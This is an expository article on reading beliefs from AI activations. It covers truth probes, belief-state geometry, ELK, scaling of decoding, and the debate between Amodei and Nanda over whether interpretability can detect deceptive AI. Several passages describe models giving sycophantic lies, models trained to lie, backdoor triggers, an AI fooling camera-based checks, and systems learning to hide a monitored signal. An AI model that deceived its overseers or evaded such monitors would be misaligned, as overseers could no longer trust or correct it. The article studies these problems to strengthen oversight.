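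The same probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, with an AUC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, is a reason to take someone's opinion seriously, so the model may have changed its mind. In that case, the probe would be correct not to detect a lie.

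A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only for particular subjects. They then added directions of both kinds to the activations of a smaller Llama model while it answered factual questions. The narrow directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. The general direction therefore did best on uniformity but worse on use, possibly because it combines factual truth with sycophancy, which doesn't help in answering factual questions.

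Researchers need a model that believes something false to tell a probe for belief from a probe for truth. *Social Priors* (2026) tests 15 versions of the model Qwen3-32B, each trained to accept one of four alternative accounts of the world and reject the other three. A probe fitted to the original model, and not adjusted afterwards, could identify which account each version accepted. Negating the claims reversed the probe's readings, as it should.

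This result is among the best for truth probes. The probe followed the change in each model, so it can't have been tracking only what is true or what most people believe. On 200 ordinary statements, its AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across the 15 versions. But at a threshold that classified one false statement in 100 as true, it typically identified only half of the true ones. The probe could also be responding to the probability the model assigns to a text, since training on an account of the world raises that probability as well as the model's acceptance of the account.

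*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same possibility for its own probes. It applies them to models playing people from the past, who would accept statements now known to be false. The direction that separates what people of an era believed from what they rejected is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. So the two distinctions are at least separate in the activations, as they would need to be for a method to tell pretence from belief.

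Most truth probes also cannot represent the absence of a belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements that the model had no basis for classifying as true or false. A probe with only two answers wrongly sorted these into "true" and "false", and a thought logger with the same fault would report beliefs the model doesn't have.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests coherence more strictly by checking whether the probabilities read from a model obey the rules of probability. They rarely do so exactly, but modest adjustments usually make them consistent. Human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, so this is no reason to deny that models have beliefs. The study treats the probabilities as estimates of how strongly the activations support a statement, not as direct measurements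 of the model's confidence.

*Did you lie* evaluates the use Karnofsky had in mind, catching a system whose statements contradict its beliefs. A fair test needs a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and the evaluation found that most existing test models don't meet this condition. It trained 13 models that do, a judgment based partly on the models' written reasoning. Every detector that used activations did much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt told them to.

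### Tracking a hidden state

The best evidence that a network can hold something like a belief comes from very small artificial worlds, in which researchers can calculate what a perfectly rational observer should believe. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), the world is a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the current state.

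One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states: $S_0$, where the next token is 0; $S_1$, where it is 1; and $S_R$, where it is random. Someone who starts watching at an unknown moment should give each state a probability of one third. Let $\eta$ be the list of the observer's probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the observer should update to

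$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

This is Bayes' rule followed by a step forward in time. The denominator, in which $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the first token is 0. The process was then in either $S_0$ or $S_R$, each of which had a prior probability of 1/3. $S_0$ always emits 0 and moves to $S_1$, so $S_1$ now has a weight of 1/3. $S_R$ emits 0 half the time and moves to $S_0$, so $S_0$ now has a weight of 1/6. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 2/3 for $S_1$ and 1/3 for $S_0$.

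| Tokens seen | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Three of these rows give the same prediction for the next token, but the observer's beliefs are different in each. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer is certain of the state and knows that the token after next will be 0, which the observer doesn't know after seeing 1 then 0. A network trained only to predict the next token could need to keep track of more than its current prediction, because the differences in belief affect later predictions.

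Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. For every sequence of tokens, they calculated the ideal probabilities $b$ and recorded the activation $a$, a list of 64 numbers. They then fitted a linear map,

$$b\approx Wa+c.$$

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The ideal beliefs for this process form a fractal in the triangle, and so did the beliefs recovered from the activations. The map still worked when the researchers fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the ideal beliefs among the sequences, all the recovered points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce the fractal from just any activations. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

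In a second process, many of the 36 possible belief states give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely followed distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2=0.95$), but not distances between the predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers.

These recovered states do better on most of the four standards than any truth probe. They are accurate and nearly follow the rules of probability. They also change correctly with the evidence, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. Uniformity means little here because the network's world has only one subject. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test use, meaning whether the network carries out Bayesian updates with these states. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*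 (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) later derived the attention patterns and intermediate geometry of such networks from a modified version of the update equation. This supports the idea that the networks compute the beliefs, although the paper also reports intermediate states that differ from those of an ideal observer.

The method requires knowing the hidden states and the probabilities of moving between them. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens and no known list of states. They expect that a network trained on natural language would have to compress its beliefs, because there would be far more possible states than numbers in an activation.

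### Looking for the same geometry in a larger model

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B without knowing the hidden states. He grouped the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by the directions they write to, then looked for groups whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He found 13 candidates. Three of the random feature groups he made for comparison passed the same screening.

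A triangle could arise without any belief if each feature covered a different part of it. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. If the shape represents a belief over several possibilities, the position should contain information that no single feature has. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least some of the data, and none of the random groups did.

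He also pushed the model's activations towards particular corners and used another model to judge whether the resulting text fitted that corner. Most candidates scored no higher than the random groups. The highest-scoring candidate, at 0.419 against at most 0.358 for a random group, was also one of the five that had passed the prediction test. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the third, first and second person, although the judging model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text.

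The results are preliminary, as Levinson says, though the method did recover all five hidden parts of an artificial process in a test on a small network. But the best candidate, even if real, concerns whether a passage is about "I" or "they", and the others mostly concern grammar and style. Keeping track of such things helps a model predict text, but they are far from beliefs about its developers or its situation.

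### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Some experiments decode beliefs that a person or a model attributes to someone else. In 2021, Mohsen Jamali and colleagues recorded single neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in people who were awake during brain surgery. The patients listened to short stories and answered questions about them. In a typical story, Tom sees a jar on a table and leaves the room, and someone then moves the jar to a cabinet. Tom still believes it is on the table. The researchers could predict better than chance from the neurons' activity whether the other person's belief was true or false. They also found neurons that distinguished the other person's belief from the patient's own.

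Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language models in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. The barista notices the swap in some versions but not in others. Linear probes could decode both what was in the pitcher and what the barista believed was in it. Changing the activations along the directions found by the probes strongly affected the models' answers to questions about the characters' beliefs, so there is also evidence that the models use this information.

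These results go further than decoding a concept, because the barista's belief can differ from the facts of the story. But that belief is part of the content the model represents, in the proposition "the barista believes that the pitcher contains oat milk". The model's own attitude to the proposition is separate, since it might believe it or merely process it as part of a story. The model's "self" belief, as the paper calls it, is only what is true in the story, which may not be what the model takes to be true of the world.

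The story also supplies the ground truth about Tom and the barista, which nobody has for the model's own beliefs. The difference between beliefs the model attributes to others and its own matters in practice. A model that reads a confident programmer's message may represent "this code is safe" as the programmer's opinion, and an auditor could mistake that opinion for the model's own.

### When several sets of beliefs fit the facts

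The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson raised the more basic problem that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain everything a person does. The sycophantic answers are an example, since a model that gives the user's wrong answer may believe the user is right and want to be accurate, or believe the user is wrong and want to please.

Decision theory makes the problem precise. Suppose that an agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value, $\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$, where $p(s)$ is its probability for situation $s$ and $u(a,s)$ is how much it values the result. For any positive numbers $k(s)$ that make the new probabilities add up to 1,

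$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)=\sum_s \big[k(s)\,p(s)\big]\left[\frac{u(a,s)}{k(s)}\right].$$

The agent on the right has different beliefs and different values, but it makes exactly the same choices.

Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to warn a user about a possible danger. If it thinks the danger has a probability of 20 per cent, and values a justified warning at 8 and an unnecessary one at −1, the expected value of warning is $0.2\times 8-0.8\times 1=0.8$. If it thinks the probability is 80 per cent, but values a justified warning at only 2 and an unnecessary one at −4, the expected value is again $0.8\times 2-0.2\times 4=0.8$. The assistant's choices could not reveal which description is right.

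*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, applies this problem to thought logging. If many sets of attitudes fit equally well, a thought logger has no single correct list to produce, and its output depends partly on its builders' choices. Smith and Chughtai (2025), researchers at Google, have a similar worry about detecting deception. They ask whether a model trained to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase is being strategically deceptive or has only acquired a reflex. In their view, such questions are difficult at best and may have no determinate answer for current models.

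Chalmers doesn't claim a complete solution, but his approach narrows the choice of interpretations. Davidson allowed an interpreter only the facts about behaviour. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about a person, including what happens inside the brain. With an AI system, researchers have nearly all the computational facts, so they can apply two principles at once. What a state represents depends on what it correlates with, according to the principle of information, and on what effects it has, according to the principle of use. Correlation works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and a state's use often fits several interpretations.

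In the warning example, an internal signal that rises with the evidence of danger would not show which belief the assistant holds, since both versions of the assistant would have such a signal. The standard of accuracy would favour a reading of 20 per cent if such situations turn out to be dangerous about a fifth of the time and the assistant is generally well informed. But this argument assumes that the system is mostly right, so it is weakest when an auditor suspects a false belief. It also requires knowing the right answer independently, which becomes harder as systems become more capable.

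Chalmers offers a separate reply to those who doubt that AI systems have minds, proposing "generalized propositional attitudes" that don't require one. Even a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Researchers can therefore look for an AI system's goals without first settling whether it has mental states, but this doesn't make the reading of those goals any more determinate.

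### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think it is a mistake for researchers to start from internal states when looking for beliefs. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and plan the whole case accordingly, without believing it. Accepted propositions guide actions, fit together reasonably well and occur across many topics, so they can satisfy much the same standards as beliefs.

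Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each changes. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A lawyer who treats a client as innocent in court, for example, might stop doing so when deciding whether to lend him money. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to detect this difference. They want researchers to begin by observing how a model behaves across many realistic situations as the evidence and the stakes vary, and to use internal methods as support.

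Relying on behaviour leaves open the possibility of deception, which was Karnofsky's reason for wanting to read internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the usual ways of eliciting beliefs work badly on language models. An economist can find out what people think is likely by offering them bets, but nobody knows whether a model cares about winning one.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), divide their question into two parts, one of which is whether language models represent the world. They argue that the models satisfy the main conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. The models' activations carry information about the world and affect what the models write, and some mirror the structure of what they represent, such as the relations between colours. Training also selects for useful representations, somewhat as evolution does. They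 therefore consider the evidence that models represent the world quite strong.

But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether models have them. They find the way models plan in games suggestive, but not enough to show that the best explanation of a model's outputs is that it is pursuing goals. They also mention that these systems may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about whether the ordinary concept of belief applies to them.

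Researchers could combine the two approaches in one experiment. They would give a model the same evidence for a statement several times, varying only how much depends on the statement being true, and record a truth probe's reading each time. If the reading rises and falls with the stakes, the probe is probably detecting something closer to acceptance. If the reading changes only when the evidence does, the case that the probe is detecting a belief is stronger.

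## Whether readout improves with scale

If the argument from reading brains to reading networks holds, beliefs should become readable with more data and better tools. Scaling up could mean collecting more data for readings researchers already make, covering more concepts, or reading more capable systems. More data has reliably improved existing decoders, but it doesn't automatically let them read new concepts. More capable systems may also be harder to read correctly because people can check fewer of the answers.

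### More data for the same reading

*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) combines eight public datasets in which 84 people looked at pictures. The recordings total 498 hours and contain 2.3 million brain responses. Some come from 3- or 7-tesla fMRI scanners. Others come from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that this activity produces.

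The decoders predicted the features that a pretrained vision network computes for each picture. Banville and colleagues scored the decoders by the average correlation between predicted and true features, using single viewings rather than averages over repeated viewings. The second column of the table compares simple linear decoders trained on similar numbers of pictures.

| Device | Correlation, linear decoder | Viewings needed for a correlation of 0.01 | Improvement from deep learning | Estimated cost per hour |
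|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.018–0.033 | 4,900–5,000 | 1.9–2.4 times | $263 |
| MEG | 0.057 | 2,300 | 1.5 times | $550 |
| fMRI, 3 tesla | 0.075–0.126 | 123–522 | 1.1–1.2 times | $935 |
| fMRI, 7 tesla | 0.238 | 57 | 1.2 times | $1,093 |

Better decoders helped most where the recordings were noisiest, but they did not make up for a poor recording. But the 7-tesla scanner's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because all its data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, where training and test pictures fall into the same few clusters. For four of the other datasets, Banville and colleagues made the task harder by removing every training picture whose category also appeared in the test.

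With every device, the correlation $R$ grew roughly with the logarithm of the recording time $t$:

$$R \approx a + b\log t.$$

On such a curve, each doubling of the data raises the correlation by the same amount, so going from one hour to two helps as much as going from 100 hours to 200. If each doubling adds 0.02, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much data.

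Banville and colleagues found no sign of a plateau. This is encouraging, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so the curve has to flatten eventually. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) gives the form that researchers often use for the error of AI models,

$$L(x) = c + A x^{-\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the amount of data or another resource and $c$ is the error that would remain however much of it there was. Over a limited range, a curve like this can look much like logarithmic growth. The absence of a plateau in a few hundred hours of recordings therefore doesn't tell us how large $c$ is.

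The benefit came mostly from recording the same people for longer. In the dataset with the most participants, going from 24 to 48 people raised the correlation by only 0.004, which could easily be chance, and in two small fMRI datasets adding people sometimes made the results worse. Other people's data can still help if the method matches brains well. Brain-IT did this and needed only an hour of scans from a new person.

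The comparison between devices changes when cost is considered. Banville and colleagues estimate that the 7-tesla data cost about $131,000 to record. They predict that spending the same amount would give a correlation of 0.36 using that scanner, 0.21 using MEG, and between 0.12 and 0.20 using EEG or a 3-tesla scanner.

Written descriptions of a network's activations improve along a similar curve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of variance their autoencoders explained grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training steps. The descriptions also became more informative, but some gains were small. On one classification test, the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. The writing got worse, and false claims remained about as common.

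In all these cases, extra data or training improved the decoding of the same target. A thousand more hours of brain recordings from people looking at photographs would produce a better picture decoder, but would include no examples of what people believe about the photographs.

### Room for more concepts

A full readout would need to cover far more concepts than researchers have found so far. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and 30 million is about 3 per cent of a billion.

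One might expect a limit on how many features a layer can hold, since its activation has only a few thousand numbers. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out this limit for features that add up linearly. If feature $j$ has strength $z_j$ and direction $a_j$, the activation is $h=\sum_j z_j a_j$. A probe $w_i$ for feature $i$ then gives the score

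$$w_i\cdot h = z_i\,(w_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(w_i\cdot a_j).$$

The first term is the signal from the feature the probe is meant to detect, and the sum is interference from other features. Suppose every feature present has a strength of 1 and adds 1 to its own probe's output and 0.02 to every other probe's. With five other features present, the interference is 0.1, which does little harm. With 100 others, it is 2, twice the signal.

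To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$ when $k$ features are present, it is enough for each one to contribute less than $\varepsilon/k$. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so $d$ has to be at least about $(k/\varepsilon)^2$. Avoiding unlucky overlaps among all $m$ features in the dictionary adds a factor of $\log m$. Garg and colleagues proved that no cleverer arrangement of directions does much better. Leaving out constants, the number of dimensions needed is

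$$d \approx k^2\log m \ \text{ for linear probes}, \qquad d\approx k\log\frac{m}{k}\ \text{ for the best nonlinear methods}.$$

The number of features present at the same time therefore matters much more than the total number. Doubling the number present roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear probes need, while going from a thousand total features to a million only doubles them. Adding a constant and a cut-off to the probe, as a sparse autoencoder does when it computes feature strengths, doesn't reduce the requirement much.

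For each activation, the nonlinear methods search for the smallest set of features that could have produced it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. A nonlinear search needs about 920 dimensions and linear probes need about 20,000, while a typical language model has around 4,000. The first two figures are rough because the formulas leave out constants, and they apply to reading every concept in every possible combination. A probe for one concept can do well on ordinary text even in a model with far fewer dimensions than that requires.

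### New combinations of known concepts

Such a probe is most likely to fail on unusual combinations. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the directions are (1, 0) for lying, (0, 1) for money and (−1, −1) for medicine. A researcher trains a probe on lies about money and on honest texts about money and medicine. The probe uses the difference between the average activations for the lies and the honest texts, which is (2, 1).

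| Text | Activation | Probe score | Reading (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about money | (1, 1) | 3 | Lie |
| Honest text about money and medicine | (−1, 0) | −2 | No lie |
| Lie about medicine | (0, −1) | −1 | No lie |

The probe classifies its training data perfectly but misses the lie about medicine, although it was trained on lies and medicine separately. The information is still there, because if at most two concepts are present and strengths can't be negative, only lying and medicine together produce (0, −1). A search given the three directions would therefore find the lie.

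Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew every concept and could withhold chosen combinations from training. With the true directions, a search got about 97 per cent of the new combinations right, even with 10,000 concepts. When the search had to learn the directions first, it scored 92 per cent against a linear probe's 83 per cent with up to 500 concepts, but with thousands of concepts it learned poor directions and did worse than the probe.

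More data helped some methods but not others. In a test with 100 concepts, the search method recovered them almost perfectly from a thousand examples. Sparse autoencoders did not catch up however many examples they were given, and did no better than ordinary probes. Applying the search method to an autoencoder's own dictionary hardly improved the results, which shows that the main problem was that the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

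The evidence from real language models is weaker, and the large failures have so far appeared only in artificial data. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the search method averaged 95.8 per cent, a linear probe 95.6 and a sparse autoencoder 94.6. But these tests used familiar combinations of concepts, because no public test in ordinary language withholds known combinations.

They would be a serious problem for Chalmers's thought logger, because propositions are combinations. A thousand people and a thousand things one could say about each already make a million simple propositions, and no training set could include more than a small fraction of the propositions a capable model might believe.

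### Looking for a rare state

Suppose that a detector for deceptive intentions is right 99 per cent of the time, both when the intention is present and when it is absent, and that the intention is present in one case in 10,000. In a million cases, 100 contain the intention, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other 999,900 cases, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

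$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 per cent. An alarm still makes the intention about a hundred times more likely than before, so the detector is useful for deciding which cases to examine. But an alarm alone would be poor grounds for concluding that a system is deceptive.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. A researcher would have to test the detector on about 30,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.01 per cent. The cases would also have to resemble those it will be used on.

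A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If each is right 99 per cent of the time and the researcher counts only cases that both flag, about half of those cases are real. The second detector adds almost nothing if both respond to the same alarming words.

Monitoring more concepts produces more false alarms. Someone who monitors a thousand unwanted states, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, should expect about ten false alarms per text even when none of those states is present.

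### When the system knows more than its examiners

A more capable model could be easier to read in one respect, because a verbalizer that starts as a copy of that model may describe activations better. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests, although they scored lower on reconstruction than the descriptions for two smaller Claude models. But the three models' autoencoders had different training budgets and settings, so this was not a controlled comparison of model size.

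A more basic difficulty is that researchers train and test readers on questions they can answer themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates what could go wrong by imagining an AI system that controls the equipment in a vault holding a diamond. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

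To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, a part added to the network that uses its internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious training data are simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. At least two quite different reporters could result:

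- A direct translator works out what the system's internal state implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
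| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so adding more such cases cannot distinguish them. They differ only in the last case, where people would give the wrong label.

Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator an advantage in training. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases, the direct translator's answers differ from those 20 labels, which raises its loss, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and has zero loss.

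Better cameras and more attentive people would move some cases from the third row of the table to the second. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on this, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool the new sensors too. Capability may also make translation harder. A person thinks about whether the diamond is in the vault, while the system might record what is at each point in space. Translating between the two is simple, but a system with less familiar concepts could need a much more complicated translation. Simulating a person would not become similarly complicated, so training might produce the simulator because it is easier to learn.

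The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes, since a human simulator seems to need only the video and the plan. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter could use the internal state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents.

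Christiano and colleagues offer these cases as counterexamples. They reject a training method if they can think of one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely, so they leave open which reporter ordinary training would find. There is some evidence that readers don't always simulate people. The probe in the previous section identified which of several contradictory accounts of the world a model had accepted, so it must have tracked what the model accepted rather than what a person would believe. But the researchers had chosen what each model would accept and could therefore check the probe's answers, whereas the diamond problem concerns facts that only the system has worked out.

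Truth probes have a simpler version of the same ambiguity, because on statements that nearly everyone agrees on, a probe for what people believe would score as well as a probe for truth.

### The optimistic case

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years. Karnofsky was less confident, giving even odds of basic mind-reading if transformative AI was less than a decade away. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

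His main reason was the recent pace of progress. Researchers had started with neurons that each responded to many unrelated things, and had since found millions of features with recognisable meanings. They had then begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that activate one another in sequence. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce Austin. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team had secretly given a model a flaw and other teams had looked for it. Several found it, some partly by using these methods.

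Amodei was less sure that interpretability tools would be ready in time. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and wanted companies to invest more in interpretability research.

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Kahn (2026) discusses in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In a passage reproduced on the web page *soup of numbers and operations*, he wrote that Anthropic could identify tens of millions of features and had begun to use such methods to audit new models before release for deception, scheming and a tendency to behave differently during tests. The number of features was still in the range he had given in 2025, so the clearer change was that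 Anthropic had put the methods to practical use.

### The sceptical case

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) in reply to Amodei's 2025 essay. He used to believe that reading internal states was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive system could fake its behaviour much more easily than its thoughts. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has equally deep problems even if models never try to hide anything.

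One of these problems is that the tools make errors and miss features, partly because of superposition. Another is that researchers have no known answers to check their results against, so they have to measure progress indirectly. The most important problem for deception is that it is hard to show that a model isn't deceptive. Finding signs of deception is informative, but a researcher who finds none may have missed them. Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90 per cent of a model, 99 per cent or 99.99 per cent.

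A commenter on his post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the rest, including any deception hidden there. A reply pointed out that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they cover. Another concern was that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could carry over things nobody has understood, for example in the exact strengths of its features.

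Nanda still values interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because its errors may differ from those of other methods, as with the second detector in the example above. He also suggests having another model read a system's written reasoning, and asking many copies of a system the same questions to look for inconsistencies. Later in 2025, Wiblin introduced an interview with him by reporting that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", because he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition leads companies to deploy very powerful ones.

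Training a system against a reading can also make that reading less reliable, because the system may learn to avoid producing the signal while the underlying problem remains.

Amodei and Nanda disagree partly because they have different standards in mind. A tool that detects most problems could meet Anthropic's goal but fall far short of the standard Nanda tentatively suggests, a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. The audits so far fall some way short of both standards. In Anthropic's test with a hidden motive, an automated investigator that could read descriptions of activations but not the training data failed in most attempts.

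Nanda makes one large exception to his pessimism. He says he can't predict what huge numbers of AIs doing research would achieve, and thinks they may well exist before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They could, for instance, inspect every feature in a dictionary in detail, which no human team could do. But people would have to decide whether to trust the AIs' reports, and could check only some of them.
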